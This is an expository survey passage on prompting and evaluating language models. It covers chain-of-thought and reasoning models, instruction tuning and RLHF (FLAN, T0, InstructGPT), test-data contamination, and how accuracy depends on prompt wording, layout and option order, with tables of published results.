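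Most of these trends did not continue in larger models. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested PaLM models with up to 540 billion weights on the eleven tasks. As size increased, performance fell and then recovered on six tasks, improved throughout on one, and kept falling on only four. TruthfulQA, whose questions were written to catch GPT-3 repeating popular misconceptions, showed a similar pattern. No size of GPT-3 beat chance, but the largest Gopher model scored more than 20% above it.

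Average performance can also drop because a higher proportion of networks fail, even while the successful ones improve. Zhao and colleagues found this on a counting task, where larger networks did worse on average within certain ranges of size.

### Asking for the steps

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, because the text passes through the same number of layers however hard the question is. If a problem needs more sequential steps than the layers can carry out, the model can't solve it in a single token. Writing out intermediate results avoids this limit, since the model can use each result in the next step. GPT-3 couldn't do this on DROP's questions about dates or on multiplication, because it had to give the answer immediately.

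Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, found that a general request was enough to make a model write out its steps. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model write its reasoning. They then fed the question and the reasoning back to the model with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is", so that it would state a final answer. Their main model was text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 with instruction tuning. These are its results on two sets of arithmetic word problems, as percentages of correct answers:

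| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Eight examples with answers only | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Eight examples with reasoning | 93.0 | 48.7 |

The five-word phrase helped far more than eight solved examples that showed only the answers. The phrase contains no information about arithmetic, so the model must already have been able to do most of the steps. Examples with written reasoning helped even more, which suggests the phrase did not bring out everything the model could do.

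Step-by-step reasoning needed a large model at first. Wei and colleagues list the zero-shot version as an ability that appeared only with 175 billion weights. The version with worked examples began to beat ordinary prompting at about 100 billion, presumably because smaller models made too many mistakes in the intermediate steps. Training models on written intermediate steps lowered the threshold. On eight-digit addition, models trained this way began to benefit from writing out the steps with only 40 million weights.

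### Models trained to reason

Reasoning models write out their steps without being asked, because their developers train them to do so. OpenAI released the first widely used one, o1, in 2024. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, described its own training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). In the experiment that led to R1, nobody showed the model how to reason. It attempted problems whose answers a program could check, and training reinforced the reasoning that led to correct answers. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

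DeepSeek reports that examples in the prompt, which had helped GPT-3, consistently made R1 perform worse. It recommends describing the problem directly and specifying the output format. In *From Medprompt to o1*, Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) had similarly found that examples lowered o1-preview's performance on medical questions.

Examples may also have become much less useful for recent models that are not primarily reasoning models. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5 models on mathematics. Worked examples gave no better results than simply asking the model to reason step by step, even when stronger models had written the examples. The examples mainly affected the format of the answer, and the models made little use of their content.

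A plausible explanation for these results is that examples showed GPT-3 what kind of answer the user wanted and how to reason. A model that understands the description no longer needs the first kind of help, and a reasoning model has learned how to reason in training. But mathematics and medical exams have familiar rules and clear answers. On other tasks, an example can still supply information that the description leaves out, such as where a particular company draws the line between a complaint and a question. A model cannot work out such a convention by reasoning if it appears nowhere in the prompt.

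### Size and training

Small models can now beat GPT-3 at tasks that once seemed to require its size. On MMLU, GPT-3 scored 43.9% with five examples in the prompt, according to *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives 52.8% for a base model with 0.6 billion weights and 73.0% for one with 4 billion, also with five examples. GPT-3 has almost 300 times as many weights as the smaller Qwen3 model, but the Qwen3 models trained on about 120 times as much text. Some of the gain may come from training on similar questions, since MMLU had been public for years.

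Aarab's 2026 comparison of zero-shot classifiers shows how much models of similar size can differ. These are the average macro-F1 scores of the instruction-tuned models on its 22 datasets:

| Model | Weights | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 0.28 |
| Gemma 3 | 1 billion | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 0.43 |
| Phi-4-mini | about 4 billion | 0.43 |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 0.65 |
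| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 0.66 |
| Mistral Nemo | 12 billion | 0.67 |

Scores generally rise with model size, but the 22-point gap between Phi-4-mini and Qwen3-4B is much larger than the 2-point gap between Qwen3-4B and a model three times its size. Aarab concludes that the design of the base model and the quality of its instruction tuning matter more than the number of weights at this scale. Llama 3.2 scored only 0.46 on sentiment, although nearly all of those datasets have two classes. Entailment models with a tenth as many weights reached 0.90, so the task doesn't require a large model. The prompt, which listed the options as a multiple-choice question, may have caused Llama's low score.

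The benefit of size also depends on what a model was trained to do. Qwen3's reranker, trained to match texts with queries, improved from 0.61 to 0.72 as it grew from 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights. The Qwen3 embedding model, which turns the text and each label description into lists of numbers and picks the closest label, improved only from 0.58 to 0.59 over the same range. The smallest Qwen3 reranker outscored Llama 3.2 by 18 points, though it has only a fifth as many weights.

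These comparisons involve models that differ in many ways. The emotion study by Piccolo and colleagues more closely matches the models it compares, Strands Decider 2B and a general model built on the same base. Training gave Strands Decider 2B a lead of almost ten points, as large a gain as doubling the model size, although the larger model had helped to train it. A small model can therefore be enough for a narrow task, though someone may first have to train a larger one to teach it.

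## Training models to follow descriptions, and whether the test tasks are still new

GPT-3 often had a skill, such as translating from Romanian, but needed an example in the prompt to show it. Researchers therefore began training models on task descriptions themselves, so that users would no longer need to supply the example. This is instruction tuning, and it works as follows:

1. Researchers collect labelled datasets for many tasks and sort them into groups, such as translation and sentiment.
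2. They write templates that turn each labelled example into an instruction, an input and the right answer.
3. They set some of the tasks aside.
4. They train a pretrained model on the rest, adjusting its weights to make the right answers more probable.
5. They test the model on the tasks they set aside, using only descriptions.

### Early tests on unseen tasks

In 2020, Weller and colleagues built a dataset called ZEST for this kind of test. Crowd workers wrote questions that could apply to any US president, dog breed or national park, such as "Can I hike to a waterfall at this national park?" Each question served as the description of one task and came with about 20 passages. Models were trained on 538 tasks and then tested on 599 others.

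A model got credit for a task only if its F1 score across all the task's passages reached 90%. The best model, Google's T5-11B, managed this on 12% of the test tasks. The standard was hard for people too, as one of the researchers tried 55 of the tasks and met it on 42%. T5 succeeded on 22% of the original questions but on only 5% of those that workers had altered slightly, for example by changing "waterfall" to "canyon". Part of this drop comes from the scoring, which gave credit for an altered question only if the model succeeded on the original too. T5 did poorly even though the test tasks were not very new, since their questions covered the same three subjects as the training questions.

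*Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions* (Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) used instructions that other researchers had written for crowd workers. The collection, Natural Instructions, has 61 tasks, such as writing a question about a passage or inventing a plausible wrong answer. The full instructions define the task and list things to avoid. They also give good and bad examples, so tests that use the full instructions are not strictly zero-shot.

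The researchers trained BART, a model with 140 million weights, on 49 tasks and tested it on the other 12. They scored it with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words an output shares with the reference answer. BART scored 13 without instructions, 20 with a one-sentence prompt, 30 with a prompt and a definition, and 32 with the full instructions. Most of the gain came from the prompt and definition. But separate copies of BART, each trained on labelled data for one task, averaged 66.

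GPT-3 scored only 24 with the full instructions, less than BART, a model over a thousand times smaller. (This was davinci-instruct, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI offered for following instructions.) The bad examples in the instructions seem to have lowered GPT-3's score. Without them, GPT-3 scored 44 and BART 35, so whether BART scored higher depended on including those examples.

### Holding out whole types of task

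A test task is not very new if the model has trained on a close relative of it. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) used a stricter test that held out whole types of task. They sorted 62 datasets into 12 clusters by type of task and wrote ten templates for each dataset. To test a cluster, they trained a model on the other clusters, leaving out any that were too similar. For example, the model they tested on entailment was not instruction-tuned on entailment or paraphrase recognition. They started from LaMDA-PT, a Google base model with 137 billion weights, and called the tuned model FLAN.

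The table compares FLAN with its base model. The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for translation, which is in BLEU. The middle column used five examples, or ten for TriviaQA:

| Test | Base model, no examples | Base model, examples in the prompt | FLAN, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2: sentiment of film reviews | 51.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| TriviaQA | 18.4 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
| English to French | 11.2 | 31.5 | 32.9 |
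| Romanian to English | 9.7 | 37.5 | 36.8 |
| ANLI, first set | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 |

On the first four tests, instruction tuning helped about as much as examples did. The base model evidently had the skills already, and tuning removed the need for examples. On ANLI, the hard test of entailment, examples did not help the base model but training on other tasks did, so tuning may have improved the skill itself. The base model's prompts came from the GPT-3 paper, and nobody had adapted them to LaMDA-PT, so better prompts might have narrowed some of the gaps.

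FLAN also beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. This count uses whichever template did best on labelled development data, so FLAN's results are not strictly zero-shot. GPT-3's result on DROP, the reading test with arithmetic, is not strictly zero-shot either. Wei and colleagues learned from the GPT-3 team that its "zero-shot" prompts for DROP had included solved questions about the same passage.

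Instruction tuning did not help where the task was simply to complete a text, possibly because an instruction adds little when the right answer is also the natural continuation. On HellaSwag, the base model scored 57.0% and FLAN 56.4%.

In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) tuned a version of T5 with 11 billion weights, called T0, and held out four types of task at once: entailment, pronoun reference, sentence completion and word meanings. T0 matched or beat GPT-3, which was 16 times as large, on 9 of 11 datasets. This is a cleaner zero-shot result than FLAN's 20 of 25 because they reported T0's median score across all the prompts for a dataset instead of picking the best prompt. T0 did better than GPT-3 on every entailment dataset. T5 had originally learned by filling in blanks and reads its input in both directions, which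 may have helped it compare sentences.

T0 had the same difficulty as FLAN with HellaSwag. Its median score was 33.7% with instructions and 57.9% without them.

### The effect of instructions, task numbers and model size

Wei and colleagues tested whether training on many tasks helps even without instructions. They trained one version of their model on bare inputs and outputs, and another on inputs labelled with the task and dataset names. When tested with ordinary instructions, the first version averaged 37.3 across four held-out clusters, the second 46.6 and FLAN 55.2. The second version rose only to 47.0 when the test also used the dataset names. FLAN's advantage therefore came partly from practice with instructions. Mishra and colleagues similarly found that adding training tasks improved BART only if the training included the instructions.

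More variety in the training tasks also helped FLAN. Its average performance on three held-out task clusters rose as the researchers increased the number of training clusters from one to seven, and showed no sign of levelling off, though adding sentiment analysis contributed almost nothing. The FLAN and T0 teams disagree about whether to write many prompts for each dataset. Extra prompts made almost no difference to FLAN, but going from one prompt to an average of 5.7 raised T0's median score on 8 of 11 datasets.

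The studies also got different results for small models. Of the five model sizes Wei and colleagues tuned, those with 68 billion and 137 billion weights improved on held-out tasks, but those with 8 billion or fewer got worse. They suggest that learning about 40 tasks used up the small models' capacity and left none for new tasks. But tuning helped a version of T0 with 3 billion weights, and it helped BART, which is far smaller, so size alone doesn't explain the harm. Sanh and colleagues suggest that T5's blank-filling pretraining and their more varied prompts made the difference, but they did not test the two separately.

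### Answering a request instead of continuing it

A base model may respond to an instruction by writing more text of the same kind. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) quotes an example from Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI. Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might respond with requests to explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. The user wants an answer, but more requests are a reasonable prediction of web text, because the prompt could be one item in a list of exercises.

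FLAN and T0 learned to answer, but mostly on tasks that researchers had designed to be easy to score. OpenAI's customers wanted other things. In a sample of their prompts, about 57% asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% for classification or answers to questions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, therefore trained GPT-3 on the judgements of about 40 contractors. They called the result InstructGPT and produced it in three steps:

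1. The contractors wrote good responses to prompts from customers and from one another, and GPT-3 trained on about 13,000 of these prompts with their responses.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's responses. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict the rankings.
3. The model from the first step wrote responses to about 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning made responses more probable if the reward model gave them high scores.

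The reward model gives each response a score r. The difference between two scores determines the probability that a contractor would prefer response A to response B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

With invented scores of 2 for A and 0.5 for B, the probability is 82%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible. The third step then maximises

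r(x, y) − β × log(p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)),

where x is the prompt, y is the response, p is the model in training and p₀ is the model from the first step. The second term penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point, because it could otherwise learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. β sets the size of the penalty.

In 85% of comparisons, contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's. The figure was 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions. Contractors even preferred the responses of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those of the GPT-3 with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues also tuned GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 datasets, and contractors preferred InstructGPT's responses to those of the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time, respectively.

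These figures measure what a small group of people liked, and two contractors agreed only about 73% of the time. But contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. InstructGPT also followed some instructions in other languages and answered questions about computer code, though over 96% of its tuning data was in English and very little concerned code. The training lowered performance on several standard tests, including DROP and HellaSwag, but mixing ordinary pretraining text into the third step greatly reduced these declines.

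### How much the model could already do

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes this training as a way to unlock abilities that GPT-3 already had, since the training used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining. This is only indirect evidence, because a little training might still teach something important.

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested the idea more directly in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*. They trained a version of Llama 2 with seven billion weights on 1,030 good responses, without the instructions that the responses answered. This model and a version trained on both instructions and responses then answered new instructions, and another language model judged which answers were better. A win rate of 50% would mean that the two were equally good. The model trained only on responses won 43.3% of the time,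 while the base model won 2.4% against the same opponent.

A further test suggests that training on responses alone worked because the base model could already match responses to instructions. It gave an instruction's own response a higher probability than a response to some other instruction 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the instruction-tuned model. The base model presumably gave other text, such as a further request, an even higher probability than any answer, but training on responses was enough to make answers likely.

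The training responses didn't even have to resemble the ones users would want. After training only on poems, Llama 2 could write recipes and biographies on request, and it won 22.9% of comparisons with the instruction-tuned version. Training on school mathematics problems gave a win rate of 23.7%, but training on chess games didn't help, with a win rate of 2.1%. In the most extreme experiment, Hewitt and colleagues left the model's weights unchanged and adjusted its next-word probabilities with three handwritten rules. The rules gradually raised the chance of ending the response, penalised repetition and changed the probabilities of 15 words, and the model won 24.4% of comparisons.

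Llama 2 might have seen instruction data during pretraining, since including it was becoming common practice. The researchers therefore repeated their main experiments with OLMo, an open model whose developers had not deliberately included any, and reached similar conclusions. However, ordinary web pages contain plenty of requests with answers, so even OLMo had probably seen many. The experiments show that it takes very little to make a base model answer requests. Making it answer well takes more, since the model with handwritten rules had a win rate of 24% and so usually gave the worse response.

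The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style or format to use. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tested this by giving a base model only the superficial part of what a tuned model had learned. Across tests of mathematics, safety, toxicity and truthfulness, the superficial part accounted for much of the improvement, especially in safety and toxicity, but not all of it.

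*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that part of the dispute comes from vague definitions. Some supporters of the hypothesis stress that tuning requires few examples, others that it has to change few weights, and others that a suitable prompt can replace it. Critics reply that on many tasks a model reaches its best performance only after much more training. These claims are compatible, because a model can start following instructions long before it does a difficult task as well as it could. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning clearly did more than change the format of its model's answers, since it made the model far better at competition mathematics.

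### Test questions in the training data

If later training mostly brings out abilities the model learned in pretraining, a good score on a held-out task may only mean that the model had already encountered similar tasks in pretraining. In the worst case, the pretraining data included the test questions themselves.

Brown and colleagues tried to prevent this by removing text that overlapped with their tests from GPT-3's training data. A bug in the filter left some overlaps in, and by the time they found it, retraining the model would have cost too much. Instead, they estimated the effect of the overlaps. They flagged every test item that shared a sequence of roughly 13 words with the training text, then compared GPT-3's score on the remaining items with its score on the full test. They flagged more than half the items in a quarter of the tests, but removing them usually changed the score little.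 One exception was PIQA, the test of everyday physical tasks, on which GPT-3 scored about three points lower without the flagged items.

Wei and colleagues repeated this analysis for FLAN, with similar results. Almost every item in DROP and SQuAD 2.0 overlapped with the training text, but nearly always in the passage and not in the question or answer. In SQuAD 2.0, both the question and the answer overlapped in only 5 of 11,153 items. Training on a Wikipedia passage may help a model a little, but it doesn't reveal the answer to a question that someone wrote later.

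This method can mislead because the unflagged items may be easier or harder than the flagged ones, which could hide the effect of contamination or create a false one. It also matches sequences of words, so it misses a question that appears in the training data in different words. Some newer checks compare meanings too. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meanings. This check covers only the tasks that the researchers created for further training, so it can't detect test questions that a model saw in pretraining.

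### Practice at the tested task

A model that has never seen a test question may still have been trained on the task. Sanh and colleagues point out that many websites consist of trivia questions with their answers, which is the same data a person would collect to train a trivia system. Removing the TriviaQA questions from the training data would leave thousands of other trivia questions.

*Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2023) used release dates to check whether models had seen examples of the test tasks in training, since a model can't have trained on a dataset released after its training data was collected. The paper tested GPT-3 models and several open models on datasets from before and after that point, controlling for difficulty. The models did better on the older datasets. On classification tasks that could not have been in the training data, they rarely did significantly better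 than a system that always gives the most common label. The paper also found further evidence of contamination by inspecting training data, getting models to reproduce examples of the tasks, and using a statistical test for whether a model had seen particular text.

The comparison of dates is suggestive but indirect. Newer datasets may differ from older ones in ways that a control for difficulty misses, especially since researchers often design new datasets to be hard for existing models. A statistically insignificant result doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability, particularly if the test is small. The comparison covers models from 2023 or earlier, so it doesn't show how well current models handle new classification tasks.

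In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) gave every model the same additional training on data relevant to the test, rather than trying to find out how much each had already received. Newer base models had scored higher on MMLU and the word problems of GSM8K than older ones that used similar amounts of computation. This advantage disappeared after the shared training. The newer models had apparently been ahead because their original training included more material like the tests. Sudden jumps in performance with model size also faded as the models were trained on the task.

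This method is useful because it doesn't require access to training data, which most companies keep secret. But it measures how well models perform after training on a task, and a user who only writes a description gives them no such training. If newer models were better at working out an unfamiliar task from its description, the shared training would hide that advantage too. The result shows that prior practice could explain the gap between old and new models, but it doesn't rule out other explanations.

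### What a zero-shot score can prove

Someone who wants to know which restaurant reviews mention prices, and who has no labelled reviews, gets a working classifier by writing one sentence. It does not matter to that person whether the model can do the task because of general reading ability, thousands of similar questions on the web, or instruction tuning on other reviews. The method is still zero-shot in a practical sense, because the user supplied no examples.

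Users have good reason to worry about leaked test questions, even if they don't care whether a task was new to the model. A model that has practised finding prices in reviews will probably do well on the user's reviews too. But if it has memorised the answers to a public test, it may do much worse on those reviews than its test score suggests.

The scientific claim is that a model can perform a type of task it has never practised, using only a description. Earlier practice would undermine this claim as much as leaked answers would. FLAN and T0 offer some support, since their instruction tuning left out whole types of task. But nobody removed those tasks from the web text used for pretraining, where people often write that one statement follows from another or explain which meaning of a word they intend. The word puzzles given to GPT-3 were probably less familiar, and it mostly failed at them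 without examples.

Sanh and colleagues also tested T0 on 14 tasks from BIG-bench that called for skills outside its tuning data, such as solving logic grid puzzles and telling facts from common misconceptions. T0 beat a large base model on 13 of them. This is better evidence of generalization to new tasks than another entailment test would be, though puzzles and misconceptions are common on the web. The same tasks would be much weaker evidence for a current model, because BIG-bench has been public for years and its questions may be in the training data.

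Writing new test questions keeps them out of existing models' training data, but it doesn't make the type of task new. If someone labels a set of restaurant reviews tomorrow for whether they mention prices, no existing model can have seen that labeled set. But a model trained on many yes-or-no questions about short texts has already practiced this type of task, so a high score on the reviews would be weak evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar type.

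## How much the wording matters and whether models use its meaning

Someone sorting restaurant reviews might ask a model "Does the customer mention prices?" or "Does this review say anything about prices?" The two questions mean the same thing, so the answers should match. If the question becomes "Was the customer delighted?", many of the answers should change. But language models' results can change when only the wording or layout of a prompt changes, and can stay the same when the prompt asks for something different.

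### Changes in layout

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied only the layout of prompts. They gave each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks ten random layouts, any of which an ordinary user might have chosen. The layouts differed in details such as capital letters, spacing, the punctuation after the label "Passage" and the numbering of the options. The tests were few-shot, with one or five solved examples in each prompt, and the examples stayed the same across layouts.

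For each task, the researchers measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst layouts. The median gap was 7.5 percentage points across several Llama 2 and Falcon models, and the largest was 76. In another test, a model sorted passages into four types of stereotype. Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised its accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing would give about 25%, so with the colons the model must have strongly favoured a wrong answer, perhaps by choosing a rare type nearly every time.

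Larger models had the same problem. With 320 layouts per task, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. The median for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 was 17.1 points. Instruction tuning and extra examples did not remove the effect either.

No layout suited every model. If one of the two larger Llama 2 models beat the other by at least two points in one layout, there was a 14% chance that it would lose by at least two points in another. Users also couldn't reliably find a good layout by making small improvements. When Sclar and colleagues made two small changes in a row, accuracy moved in the same direction both times only about a third of the time, as it would by chance.

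### Changes in wording

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, did the same for the wording of instructions, with 20 models and 39 tasks. For 25 of the tasks, GPT-3.5 wrote paraphrases and a member of the team removed the faulty ones, which left around 200 per task. For the other 14, they used paraphrases that people had written after the models were trained, so the models could not have seen them. The paraphrases written by people produced similar variation.

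Some tiny changes had very large effects, as these examples show:

| Model | Instruction | Accuracy | Change | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL | Write a word that excludes the letter … | 19% | "lacks" for "excludes" | 81% |
| Flan-T5-large | Write a word that excludes the letter … | 54% | "lacks" for "excludes" | 12% |
| GPT-3.5 | Compare the length of … and …. Which one is longer? | 4% | Quotation marks around the two words | 70% |
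| GPT-3.5 | Which word has a greater number of letters, … or …? | 55% | Quotation marks around the two words | 24% |
| text-davinci-002 | Which word is a rhyme for …, … or …? | 8% | A colon for the first comma | 85% |

The same edit could help one model and harm another, or help a model on one version of a question and harm it on another version. But Mizrahi and colleagues chose these pairs because the differences were striking, and many edits had little effect. For instance, replacing "create" with "generate" changed average accuracy by 7 points or less for 15 of the 16 open models.

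The wording also affected which model looked best. On one reasoning task, T0++, a version of T0 trained on more datasets, came first of 11 models with one instruction and ninth with another. Rankings from different wordings agreed strongly on only two of the 25 tasks with automatic paraphrases. The result of comparing models with a single instruction may therefore depend as much on the instruction as on the models.

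### Answers that the scoring misses

Part of this variation comes from the way researchers score answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the questions from six tests in 12 templates. They scored the answers once by conventional methods and once by asking another language model whether each answer matched the correct one. One of the models was Gemma 2, a Google model with nine billion weights. Under label scoring, a conventional method, its accuracy on the harder ARC science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a language model judged the answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

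The likely reason is that a new template changes how a model phrases its answer, and a rigid scoring method then misses correct answers. On a mathematics test whose scoring program could recognise equivalent expressions, the conventional scores were about as stable as the judge's. Sclar and colleagues' results also depended on the scoring method. A single layout change moved accuracy by at least five points in 24% of cases when a program checked the start of the written answer, but in only 11% with label scoring.

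This objection matters more for judging a model's ability than for using the model. A developer whose software relies on label scoring will get the unstable results regardless of what the model could have written. Stable averages can also hide changes in individual answers. When people checked a sample of 50 questions from each of the six tests, the model was right with all 12 templates or wrong with all 12 on 73% of the questions. On the other 27%, whether the answer was correct depended on the template. For GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 48%.

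### The order of the options

When a prompt lists the possible answers, a model may favour a position in the list regardless of which answer is there. Piccolo and colleagues tested for this in their emotion study with four versions of the question, arranged so that each of the four emotions appeared once in each position. A model with no preference would choose each position 25% of the time. Qwen3.5-2B chose the first position 35.6% of the time, while the three decision models and GPT-6 Luna were within 1.4 percentage points of 25% for every position.

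Qwen's preference also depended on the language of the instructions. It rose to 17.6 points when the researchers translated the instructions from Italian into English. On the German, Spanish and French texts, it fell from 11.5 points to 3.9 when the instructions were in the same language as the text. Label scoring didn't reduce the bias, which suggests that it arises before the model starts to write.

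If a user always lists "joy" first, a model that favours the first option will choose "joy" too often, and the result will look like a bias towards the word. Averaging over several orders separates the position bias from any bias towards the word. A fixed correction for position would be harder to design because the effect varies. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), which compares nine models with people on survey questions, reports that option-order effects differ between models in both size and direction.

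### Choosing the best wording

One way to deal with this sensitivity to wording is to try several prompts on labelled examples and keep the best. This is sensible for a company that will use one fixed prompt thousands of times, but the result is no longer zero-shot, because the labels helped to choose the prompt. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021), Perez, Kiela and Cho made a similar objection to few-shot results for which researchers had chosen the prompt using many additional labelled examples.

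The best score is also likely to be too high. Suppose that ten wordings all have a true accuracy of 70%, and that a user tests each on 100 labelled reviews. (These numbers are invented.) Chance alone gives the measured accuracies a standard deviation of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 0.046,

or 4.6 points. If the chance errors are independent, the highest of the ten scores will average about 77%, although no wording is better than any other. Testing every wording on the same reviews reduces the exaggeration, since a hard review lowers all the scores, but it does not remove it. Mizrahi and colleagues therefore advise developers to check the chosen wording on fresh examples.

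A user without labeled examples cannot tell which wording is best and should expect accuracy closer to the average, which can be far lower. On a rhyme-finding task, Falcon-7B's accuracy was 74% with the best instruction but averaged 17% over all the instructions. The T0 team reported the median over all prompts, which gives a better idea of what such a user will get than the FLAN team's choice of the best template. Schick and Schütze also saw a gap between average and best templates, and they combined several templates instead of picking one.

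The prompts behind GPT-3's published results may have been unusually good. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) could reproduce GPT-3's zero-shot score on RTE, which tests whether one text implies another, only with the exact prompt from the GPT-3 paper. With all their other prompts, including clear instructions, GPT-3 did no better than guessing. Webson and Pavlick suspected that the GPT-3 team had chosen that prompt because it scored well.

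### How stable current models are

The best current systems are much less sensitive to wording, at least on simple classification. Piccolo and colleagues measured the standard deviation of macro-F1 across their four versions of the question, none of which they had selected with labelled data:

| System | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|
| Jev | 0.8 |
| OpenAI Decisions | 0.9 |
| Strands Decider 2B | 1.2 |
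| GPT-6 Luna | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 7.3 |

Some of this small variation would occur even if the prompt stayed the same. GPT-6 Luna can give different answers to the same prompt, and when the researchers ran every version twice, 4.6% of its answers changed. Repeating a prompt changed the model's score about as much as rewording it did.

Qwen3.5-2B, by contrast, scored 31 points higher with its best prompt version than with its worst on one small Italian dataset. Answers that the scoring missed can't explain this gap, because nearly all of Qwen's answers named exactly one of the four emotions, and label scoring was just as unstable. The four versions differed in both wording and option order, so the study doesn't show how much each contributed, though Qwen's preference for the first option was presumably part of the cause.

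Stability depends on more than model size. Strands Decider 2B is about six times as stable as Qwen3.5-2B, which is the same size, and more stable than the larger Qwen3.5-4B, whose standard deviation was about 2.4 points.

On questions about values, some models are now more consistent than people. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, people gave matching answers to differently worded versions of a question about 85% of the time, while eight of the nine models did so 100% of the time. This consistency is a drawback for researchers who want a model to imitate survey respondents, but it is useful for tasks like sorting reviews.

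A harder test of consistency is whether a model gets an easy task right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam. The questions come in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When the models had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, their average fell to 85.8%, and the best model scored 92.4%.

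This drop does not measure sensitivity to wording. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, the variants also change the objects or the layout, so some may be harder than others. Requiring several correct answers also lowers any score below 100%. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get four questions in a row right only 88.5% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also selected for difficulty, keeping an original question only if at least one of five recent models had failed it. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception. The test does show that a model that usually handles a simple request may still fail on a repeat or a close variant, which matters if nobody checks the output.

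### Irrelevant and misleading instructions

A model that gives the same answers to every paraphrase may have understood them all or ignored them all. To find out which, a researcher has to change what the instruction means. Webson and Pavlick did this for textual entailment, mainly with RTE. Each item consists of a premise and a hypothesis, and the model has to say whether the premise implies the hypothesis. They wrote more than 30 templates of five kinds:

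| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Instructive | [premise] Are we justified in saying that "[hypothesis]"? |
| Moderately misleading | [premise] Can that be paraphrased as: "[hypothesis]"? |
| Extremely misleading | [premise] Is this a sports news? [hypothesis] |
| Irrelevant | [premise] Single-family zoning is bad for American cities. "[hypothesis]"? |
| Null | [premise] [hypothesis] |

The label words were "yes" and "no" in every case. A moderately misleading template describes a task that resembles entailment but would often have different answers. An extremely misleading one describes an unrelated task.

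Most of the tests were few-shot. The researchers trained ALBERT (a relative of BERT), T5 and T0 on small sets of labelled examples, from 4 to 256 for most models and 16 for the largest. They trained a separate copy for each template, always on the same examples. GPT-3 instead received up to 16 solved examples in its prompt. If the models used the instructions as people do, a clear instruction should have helped them learn faster than an irrelevant remark about zoning.

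Models learned as fast with irrelevant templates as with instructive ones, whatever the number of examples. Misleading templates had no consistent effect. T0 did better with moderately misleading templates than with extremely misleading ones, while the reverse was true for ALBERT. Only the null templates were clearly worse for most models, and even some of these worked well for ALBERT once it had 32 examples.

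With no examples, every model except the T0 family was barely above chance, so a lack of difference between templates meant little. The next table shows where instructive templates did significantly better than the other kinds:

| Model | Labelled examples | Than moderately misleading | Than extremely misleading | Than irrelevant | Than null |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0, 3 billion weights | 0 | No | No | No | Yes |
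| T0, 11 billion | 0 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| T0++, 11 billion | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| T0++, 11 billion | 16 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 16 | No | No | No | Yes |

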